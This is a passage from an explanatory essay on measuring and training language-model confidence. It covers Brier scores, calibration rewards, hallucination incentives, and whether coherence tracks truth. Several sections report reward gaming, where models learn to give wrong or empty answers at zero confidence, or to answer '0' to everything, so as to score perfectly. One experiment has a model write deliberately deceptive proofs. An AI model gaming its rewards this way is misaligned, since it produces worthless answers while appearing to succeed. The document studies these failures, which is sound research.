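Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. Its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the first group and 0 in the second, so its calibration error, the average of these gaps, is 0.05.

### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule, like the one that pays reviewers in peer prediction, gives people the best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known example, from Glenn Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Douven used this rule to score models' forecasts.

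The proof that it rewards honesty is short. If the real probability is $p$, the expected score for stating $q$ is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only if $q = p$. Someone whose real probability is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.33 for saying 90%, and 0.40 for saying 100%.

"Real probability" needs some interpretation here, because bats either are or aren't blind. It can mean the forecaster's own degree of belief, or how often statements like this one are true given what the forecaster has to go on. The scores for "Bats are blind" are:

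| Stated probability | Score if bats can see | Score if bats are blind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A model that states 60%, in line with how often it answers "yes", scores 0.36. It would have done better to say 50%.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose half of 100 statements are true. One forecaster gives every statement a 50% probability of being true. Another gives 90% to 50 of the statements, 45 of which are true, and 10% to the rest, five of which are true. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first one's probabilities don't help distinguish true statements from false ones.

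The Brier score does distinguish them, at 0.25 and 0.09. It is the sum of three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, which is zero for both forecasters. Uncertainty is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for both, because half the statements are true. Resolution is the squared gap between the groups' frequencies and the overall rate, which is zero for the first forecaster and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for the second. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that calibration error measures reliability but not resolution.

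One of the methods Finlay and colleagues compared trained a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before it started reasoning. The model's calibration error on mathematics was only 0.023, the second lowest of seven, but a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one just 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The model was right on 82.8% of the problems, and its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the $0.828 \times 0.172 = 0.142$ that a forecaster would get by always saying "82.8%".

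### Who supplies the outcomes?

If a disease blinded every bat overnight, the Brier score for giving "bats are blind" a 60% probability would improve from 0.36 to 0.16, although the model and its texts would be the same. The scores in CCS, ICM, voting and peer prediction would not change. Some versions of debate and majority training would respond to the change, but only because someone has added a tool or source that the judge can consult. The Brier score is the closest match to the correspondence theory because its formula includes the fact, as $a$, and compares the model's stated probability with it.

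However, someone has to look at the bats and fill in $a$, which amounts to providing an answer key, so training on calibration isn't unsupervised. If training has ended, only the score changes overnight, and the model's confidence is still 60% in the morning. We can trust its confidence on new questions only as far as they resemble the questions on which it was scored.

The proof also works for anything else substituted for $a$. When the outcomes are opinions, a proper scoring rule measures how well a model predicts a consensus. If 70% of annotators believe that bats are blind, and a randomly chosen annotator supplies the label, the best probability to state is 70%. If the label is the annotators' majority opinion, the best probability is 100%. A model could be perfectly calibrated against these labels while being wrong about bats, and its score wouldn't change after the disease until the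 annotators heard about it.

Benchmark keys usually follow the facts more closely, but "correct" then means "matches the key". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as correct on one dataset only if it matched the reference text exactly, and on several others if a small Llama model judged it correct. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a fact but expects to word one in ten correct answers differently from the key. Its best confidence under exact matching is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 85.5\%$. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because marking errors on other problems can make training unstable.

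Missing outcomes cause a similar shift. Raghu and colleagues score an AI agent's running estimates of whether it will complete a task, and some tasks hit a step limit before anyone knows the result. If those tasks are counted as failures, the best estimate to report is the probability that the agent finishes in time and succeeds. An agent with an 80% chance of success and an independent 50% chance of finishing in time should then report 40%.

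### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding each correct answer with 1 and each wrong answer with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$. They then subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

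$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

| Answer | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 1 |
| Correct | 60% | 0.84 |
| Correct | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong | 60% | −0.36 |
| Wrong | 100% | −1 |

One might worry that a model would choose answers it knows to be wrong, since it is easy to be calibrated about those. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. Whatever the answer, the best confidence to state is its real probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is then

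$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which rises with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be correct.

If the model assigns a 60% probability to "yes" being the right answer about bats, its expected reward is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ for "yes" and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ for "no", which favours "yes". But a correct answer key marks "no" as right, so "yes" at 60% confidence receives a reward of −0.36 and "no" at 40% receives 0.64. Training on these rewards therefore pushes the model towards "no", whereas a majority reward would push it towards "yes".

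Not every proper scoring rule is safe to use this way. Let $S(p, 1)$ be the penalty for stating $p$ when the answer is correct and $S(p, 0)$ the penalty when it is wrong. If a correct answer earns $\lambda$, accuracy is safe only if

$$S(p, 1) - S(p, 0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } p$$

With the Brier score, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, but with the logarithmic score it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which has no upper limit. If a model is 60% sure of its answer, its expected reward under the logarithmic score is about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0.

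Damani and colleagues compared the logarithmic and Brier scores in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next. When trained with the logarithmic score, it soon learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence. Because "−1" wasn't one of the options, the model was perfectly calibrated but never correct. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score did slightly worse than the Brier score but did not cause this collapse.

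### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the training questions and both from another third, which made the answers to those questions less certain. They also tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

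| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it did better than the alternatives, but its calibration error of 0.21 was still large. A model trained on mathematics had calibration errors of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

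The model trained only on correctness was badly overconfident. Outside HotpotQA, answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% were right only about 30% of the time. The model seemed well calibrated on the common-sense questions only because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100% and it happened to get about 90% of them right.

Weighting each vote by the trained model's stated confidence also beat a plain majority vote on average over seven datasets, whereas Althoubi found no significant gain from confidence weighting. This difference may be because the trained model had learned its confidence from outcomes. Its confidences in rival answers to the same HotpotQA question also added up to roughly 100%, although the reward did not require this. On other datasets, the totals were often higher.

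The proof shows that the reward favours accuracy, but not that training will reach the best answers. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that models trained with the calibration reward were less accurate on mathematics than models trained for correctness alone. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% with the calibration reward and 56.9% without it, and a Llama model reached 52.1% and 59.5%. This may be partly because $p^2$, the expected combined reward of a model with honest confidence, is almost flat when $p$ is small. Raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to that reward, compared with 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness alone.

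### Confident failure

A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting no confidence in it. If it answered "Are bats blind?" with "Tuesday" at 0% confidence, it would get a perfect Brier score of zero. Damani and colleagues continued training an already accurate model on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

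The model's confidence matches the outcomes perfectly, but only because it correctly predicts that all its answers are wrong. This resembles the models that learned to answer "0" to every question under majority rewards, except that here the outcomes needed to compute the Brier score also show that accuracy is zero.

Finlay and colleagues prevent this by keeping a reward for correct answers. Another solution is to apply the calibration reward only to the text after the answer, so it can't change the answer. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, this kept accuracy at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

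### Two successors from 2026

Finlay and colleagues argue that a model should output two confidence estimates, one before reasoning and one after. The first can only estimate the model's chance of solving the problem, so they score it against the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The second applies to the particular answer the model has written, so they score it against whether that answer is correct. If 12 of 32 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 37.5% on every attempt, while the target for the second is 100% on the 12 successful attempts and 0% on the other 20.

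On mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut the calibration error from 0.092 with Damani and colleagues' reward to 0.028. Accuracy was 78.0% with the new method and 78.6% with theirs. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the new method's calibration error was slightly lower on mathematics (0.022 against 0.029) and much lower on hard science questions (0.025 against 0.130). The mathematics figures probably look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report. Even with the new method, the larger model did badly on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, getting about 5% right with a calibration error of 0.40.

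Lee and Lee also ask for two numbers, but both come with the answer: a confidence $c_a$ in the answer and a confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the combined reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer gets a smaller reward if the model gives high confidence to the answer but low confidence to the reasoning, or the reverse. A wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model gave high confidence to the reasoning behind it. This scoring method recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.7% for the Llama model. On unfamiliar datasets, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16.

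The answer key determines which of the two penalties applies. Without a key, a trainer could still reward the model when its two confidences match, but the model could earn that reward by always claiming 100% for both.

### Confidence without outcomes

Several methods estimate confidence from the model alone. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. This worked better when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. The estimate measures a form of coherence, which is how well an answer fits with everything else the model has learned and with any other answers it sees. The researchers needed an answer key to check the estimate's calibration.

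*Semantic entropy* measures agreement instead. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, building on earlier work by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar. The model answers a question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If group $C$ has a share $p(C)$ of the probability, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_C p(C) \log p(C)$$

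The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread out. For the bat question, with 60% "yes" and 40% "no", it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. The method therefore correctly flags the model as unreliable on this question, although it can't determine which answer is right.

But if the model undergoes the two rounds of majority training in the earlier example, it answers "yes" 86% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.41. The model looks more reliable because it gives the same wrong answer more often. The method in the 2024 paper is meant to detect arbitrary errors that vary between samples, and the paper explicitly excludes misconceptions that a model has learned and repeats.

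*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) rewarded a model for *self-certainty*, which is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from evenly spread. The paper reported gains in mathematics similar to those from training on correct answers. The simplest reward of this kind is the probability the model gives to its own answer. On the bat question, this reward is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", so training favours "yes", as it does with majority rewards.

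A model's internal certainty carries some information about truth. Damani and colleagues tested the average probability of the tokens in an answer, using the model trained only on correctness. On HotpotQA, this measure ranked correct answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, better than any other method they compared. But its calibration error was 0.36, because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then wrote it down with near certainty. Lee and Lee used a similar measure on Qwen3-8B. It ranked answers correctly 76% of the time on mathematics but 50% of the time, no better than chance, on unfamiliar datasets, and no one could have known where it would fail without checking outcomes.

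### Why models guess

Language models often invent an answer when they could say they are unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame both pretraining and the way developers test models.

Their argument about pretraining compares producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose that someone uses the model's probabilities to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid and false statements, and gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them wrong. The share of false statements among those the model produces is then

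$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated as a predictor of text. Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model's probabilities misclassify 40% of statements about birthdays and $\delta$ is zero, at least 79% of the birthdays it produces are wrong. This holds even if every training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% wrong.

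"Calibrated" has a different meaning in this argument, where it describes the probabilities a model gives to possible outputs. A model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. It is then calibrated as a text predictor, but whichever date it produces is almost certainly wrong. If it also had to state its confidence in that date, the calibrated number would be about 0.3%.

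Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly on these scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, cites results from the SimpleQA benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

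They propose to state a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention costs nothing, it pays to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds

$$t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the threshold is 50%, so a model that is 60% sure about bats should answer. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, so it should abstain. This scoring teaches a model less than the Brier score does, because it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the combined reward.

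The 2026 paper also tested how one method of reducing errors affects benchmark scores. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and gave an answer only if they judged the two attempts consistent. This reduced wrong answers but also accuracy, so a developer who cares about the usual ranking has a reason not to adopt it. Because the method relies on agreement, it also favors the answer a model already gives more often. On the bat question, two attempts agree on "yes" 36% of the time and on "no" 16% of the time, so when the model answers, it says "yes" 69% of the time, up from 60%.

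In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the argument about incentives. They say that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can only continue text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether the model knows something. They conclude that better scoring might make models guess less often, but only an outside check on the facts can eliminate false answers. Their system compares each claim with a structured database and blocks any that fail.

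The claim that models cannot withhold answers is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation of text. OpenAI (2025) makes the same point in its summary *Why language models hallucinate*. Damani and colleagues' results also count against the claim that models have no basis for abstaining. On unfamiliar datasets, their trained model gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones 68% of the time. But Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that confidence learned from text is not access to the facts, and that some errors need an outside check. Their database is one such check, though it is only as reliable as its entries. Penalizing wrong answers also requires an outside source to identify which answers are wrong.

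The company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of these on which it guessed instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both models produce text one token at a time, so this alone can't explain the difference. The drop fits the view that training and incentives matter, although OpenAI may also have changed much else between the two models.

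A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in September, at 1%. A model can reach 0% by answering "I don't know" to every question. The rates also cover different questions for each model, since a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess on, and those may be harder or more obscure.

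## What the methods share and where they differ

| Method | What it rewards | Nearest theory of truth | False labels that score perfectly | Where facts come in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Confident, opposite labels for opposite answers | Coherence | Any yes-or-no feature, such as "Banana" | Training texts, through the activations |
| ICM | Labels the model can predict from one another | Coherence | Any consistent set in which the other labels make each one certain | Training texts, through the model's predictions |
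| Self-consistency voting | The most frequent answer | Consensus | Any unanimous mistake | Training texts, through the model's answers |
| Majority training | Matching the most frequent answer | Consensus | One answer to everything, such as "0" | Training texts, and a program if someone adds one |
| Peer prediction | Answers that help predict other answers | Consensus, without a reward for matching | No fixed maximum, but reversing every answer scores as well as honesty | Training texts of the participants and the expert |
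| Debate | Answers that survive argument | Pragmatist (Peirce's version) | Any mistake the judge accepts | The judge's knowledge, and anything the judge can look up |
| Calibration | Probabilities that match outcomes | Correspondence | None for a fixed list of statements, if the recorded outcomes are right | The outcomes |

The first five methods all get their facts from the models' training texts, which suggests that they may be doing much the same thing in different ways. Qiu and colleagues argue for a version of this idea in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They claim that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which a model assigns the highest joint probability.

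### Answers that are probable together

Take a list of questions and give each one an answer. Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of the whole set $\pi$ as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

The model predicts the first answer given no other answers, the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability of all the answers, so coherence is the logarithm of that product. In theory, the order of the questions doesn't affect the result, but in a real language model it does somewhat.

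Their example concerns which sauce people use for burgers and for fries:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fries: mayonnaise** | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Fries: ketchup** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| **Fries: other** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For each food taken separately, mayonnaise is less likely (30%) than any alternative (35% each). But mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair, with a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 = -1.74$, compared with $\log_2 0.175 = -2.51$ for mustard and ketchup.

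When there are many questions, there are too many sets of answers to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique. They repeatedly pick a question and have the model answer it again with all the other current answers in the prompt. In the long run, each set comes up in proportion to its probability. Raising the probabilities to a power $\beta$ above 1 favours the most probable sets more strongly. The mayonnaise pair comes up 30% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 79% with $\beta = 5$.

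Searching for the best combination can correct a popular mistake. Suppose that a model has learned from writers with these combinations of beliefs, and gives each combination a probability equal to its share (the figures are invented):

| Beliefs | Mistakes scatter | Mistakes go together |
|---|---|---|
| Bats can see, goldfish remember for months | 40% | 40% |
| Bats are blind, goldfish remember for months | 30% | 10% |
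| Bats are blind, goldfish forget within seconds | 30% | 50% |

In both columns, 60% of writers think bats are blind, so a vote returns the myth. In the first column, the most coherent set of answers is correct, because the writers who are wrong about bats disagree with one another about goldfish. In the second, writers who believe one myth mostly believe the other, and the most coherent set is wrong about both animals. Like voting, coherence optimisation therefore depends on writers making different mistakes, but it needs their whole combinations of mistakes to differ.

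ICM's score predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones, which can change the result a great deal. If only 1% of people used mayonnaise for both foods and nobody used it for one alone, each answer would still predict the other with certainty. The pair would get a perfect mutual predictability of 0, but a coherence of only $\log_2 0.01 = -6.64$. A small sect with its own answer to every question could also get perfect mutual predictability. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two scores are close when there are so many questions that a few more answers hardly change any prediction.

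Coherence can also be interpreted as length. With the best possible code, a message of probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair 2.51. The most coherent set of answers has the shortest description for someone who already has the model. Preferring short descriptions can favor truth, since facts follow patterns and a list of unrelated errors is long. But it can also favor a myth that people repeat constantly, because the model determines which descriptions are short.

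### What the main theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a learner that has correct answers to $N$ questions and wants to answer the rest. It chooses the set of answers with the best accuracy on those $N$ questions after subtracting a penalty for a long description. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the guarantee fails, and write $b$ for $\log_2(1/\delta)$. Otherwise, the accuracy of the chosen set satisfies

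$$\alpha \ge \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[\alpha] - \sqrt{\frac{2b}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{Nb}}\,\Big(H[\mathcal{Q}] + \mathrm{KL}[\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P}]\Big)$$

$\mathcal{P}$ supplies the probabilities that determine description length. $\mathcal{Q}$ is any distribution over sets of answers chosen for comparison, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[\alpha]$ is its average accuracy. $H$ measures how spread out $\mathcal{Q}$ is, and KL measures how badly $\mathcal{P}$ approximates it. (The published theorem has the opposite sign in front of $H$, but its proof supports this version, and the conclusion is the same.) Only the KL term depends on $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the correct answers come from, the $\mathcal{P}$ closest to $\mathcal{D}$ gives the best guarantee. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available.

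They acknowledge that this result has limits. The method maximises a lower bound on accuracy, but one could subtract something from any valid bound and call whichever method maximises the remainder optimal. The result also concerns worst cases, so another method could do better on typical ones. They have not compared coherence with other penalties experimentally.

The theorem also needs labels, because $N$ is in the denominator of both penalties and the formula is undefined when $N = 0$. The theorem assumes that $b$ is much larger than the number of bits in the description. Suppose the description takes 20 bits and $b$ is 200. The first penalty is then $\sqrt{400/N}$, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 400 labels, and reducing that penalty to 0.1 takes 40,000. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture and an informal argument for optimising coherence without labels,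 which is what unsupervised methods do.

They reply that the pretrained model already contains the labels, because its training texts contain the answers to many questions. The paper defines accuracy as agreement with answers drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and this reply makes $\mathcal{D}$ ambiguous. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of answers in human text, a pretrained model approximates it well, but "accuracy" then means agreeing with what people write. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only true answers, accuracy means giving true answers, but we need a further reason to think that a model of human text approximates $\mathcal{D}$ well.

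Qiu and colleagues state that, to avoid coherent falsehoods, the true set of answers must have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model, but this condition isn't sufficient. When the myths about bats and goldfish occur together, the true set takes 1.32 bits and the average is 1.36, so the condition holds. But the set with both myths takes only 1 bit, so coherence optimisation chooses it.

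### Debate without a judge

The paper calls debate an exact instance of coherence optimisation. In the paper's version of debate, one copy of a model explains why a claim is correct, another explains why it is incorrect, and each keeps rewriting its argument in response to the other's latest one. This resembles Gibbs sampling with two questions.

Irving and colleagues' game has a judge who picks a winner, while this process ends with an argument on each side and no verdict. In their game, a debater has reason to look for an argument that the opponent can't answer. Coherence favours any two arguments that the model rates as likely to appear together, so a familiar exchange of clichés about bats might score very well. The result therefore applies to models that revise their answers in response to each other, and it doesn't explain why debate with a judge works when it does.

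Even for this version, the published algorithm doesn't do what the paper claims, because both sides rewrite at the same time. Suppose one side chooses the sauce for burgers and the other the sauce for fries, and impossible pairs have a tiny probability so that neither side gets stuck. Each side then responds to a choice that the other is replacing, and in the long run their choices become independent. Mayonnaise for both comes up $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of the time instead of 30%, and 42% of the pairs combine mayonnaise with another sauce, although almost nobody eats that combination. If the two sides take turns, the pairs settle at the right proportions.

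### Experiments and over-optimisation

Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. In the first, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when told to, wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read them one at a time. The researchers then measured how much more probable groups of about five solutions to related problems were together than separately, and the honest solutions scored higher.

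This result is promising, but the measure differs from coherence as the theorems define it because it subtracts the probabilities of the separate solutions, as the peer-prediction score does. Those probabilities favoured deception. It is also unclear whether the measure would detect deception that nobody had asked for.

The second experiment optimised coherence directly. In each of 100 runs, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds of sampling. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on those problems and from about 30% to about 40% on others. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking the best of 40 noisy rounds inflates that figure. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with its own prompts, so the method may mostly have recovered an ability that the original prompt didn't elicit.

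Early versions of this experiment were unstable, and some runs collapsed into a narrow range of coherent but inaccurate answers. The researchers reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt. The text also became unnatural after many rounds, and they recommend stopping early, using fewer questions or sampling less greedily. All three remedies require a way to notice that the answers are getting worse.

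One example used 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific prompts and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, and the model eventually described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The score improved because sixteen answers in one style are easier to predict from one another than answers in two. Qiu and colleagues say they chose the set-up that showed this effect most clearly, and that two others gave less consistent results.

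In a further experiment, coherence scores from larger pretrained models agreed better with a ranking of chatbots, while models trained on human ratings lost some of this advantage. The researchers treat the ranking as a measure of truthfulness, but it comes from users voting for the reply they prefer.

### Does coherence make truth more likely?

Philosophers have studied this question with probability theory since the 1990s. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that "coherence, per se, is not truth conducive" (quoted in Merricks 1995, *On Behalf of the Coherentist*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their objection with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" explains both and makes the set more coherent, but the three claims can't be more likely to all be true than the original two.

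Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson answered in 2002 that we should also count the reports of each claim as evidence. The larger set can then be more probable. The objection also has little force against ICM or coherence optimisation, because they compare different labels for the same claims and so never gain coherence by adding a claim.

The encyclopedia also rejects joint probability as a measure of coherence. Two witnesses who both name John agree more than two who say "John or James" and "John or Mary", yet in both cases the joint probability is just the probability that John did it. Qiu and colleagues therefore maximise something closer to the model's probability that every answer is true. If the model's probabilities were right, the highest-scoring set of answers would trivially be the one most likely to be entirely true, but the hard part is establishing whether they are right, and the score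 can't be used to do that.

Agreement between witnesses can make a claim more probable, but only if the witnesses speak independently and each is at least slightly reliable, as the philosopher C. I. Lewis described in 1946. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and every witness names John. Each witness is right 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random.

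| Witnesses who name John | Independent, each right 30% of the time | Independent, each guessing at random | First right 30% of the time, others repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 86% | 10% | 30% |

The figures show the probability that John is guilty. In the first column, three poor witnesses provide good evidence when they agree, because false witnesses would probably have named different people. In the second, agreement adds nothing, contrary to Laurence BonJour's claim that independent agreement could support a conclusion even if no witness had any credibility alone. Michael Huemer and Olsson proved that it can't, on the usual definitions of independence and credibility.

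Even good witnesses don't make coherence a reliable guide. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent, partly reliable and equally good. Bovens and Hartmann put the question in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* as whether coherence makes a separate contribution to how far we should believe a set of reports. Two invented sets of three claims show why it can't always do so:

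| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 20% | 20% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |
| Chance all are true, after reports from poor witnesses | 53% | 50% |
| Chance all are true, after reports from good witnesses | 91% | 96% |

Here poor witnesses are half as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, and good witnesses are a tenth as likely. Set A is more likely to be entirely true if the witnesses are poor, and Set B is if they are good. A measure calculated from only the first four rows must rank the sets the same way for both kinds of witness, so its ranking will be wrong for one kind.

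Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson showed that if any coherence measure scores their agreement differently depending on how probable the claim was beforehand, there is a level of witness reliability at which the less coherent case is more likely to be true.

These results rule out a guarantee that higher coherence means higher probability, but the two could still tend to go together. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, they usually did on almost every established measure of coherence. For language models, the assumption of independence is the larger worry. Samples from one model are like the witnesses in the last column of the table about John, and models trained on much the same texts are close to that case.

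### Incoherence as a sign of error

Incoherence is more informative. Joyce (1998) proved in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. "Coherent" here means obeying the laws of probability. Philosophers have disputed the conditions that the proof places on measures of accuracy, but the result is easy to check with the Brier score, added up over two statements:

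| P("Bats are blind") | P("Bats are not blind") | Score if bats are blind | Score if bats can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The first row is incoherent because the probabilities add up to 140%. Subtracting 20 points from each gives the second row, which has a lower (better) score in both cases. So anyone who holds the first row's probabilities has a reason to switch to the second row's, even if they know nothing about bats.

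But the second row still favours the myth that bats are blind. The third row is just as coherent, and it is much better than the second if bats can see and much worse if they are blind. No coherent pair beats another in both cases, so choosing between them requires information about bats. The theorem justifies repairing an inconsistency, but it doesn't show which consistent view is right.

Recent tests have used incoherence in this way to find errors without an answer key. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. Someone who gives 90% and 50% to the two statements about bats would pay £1.40 for a pair of bets that always returns £1. The paper found substantial incoherence in forecasts about share prices, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse.

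Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven leading models agree with themselves when they reach a probability by two routes. A model might have to judge a claim from a news source whose past record it can see. Suppose it gives the source a 60% chance of being careful, and the claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. Together these imply

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$$

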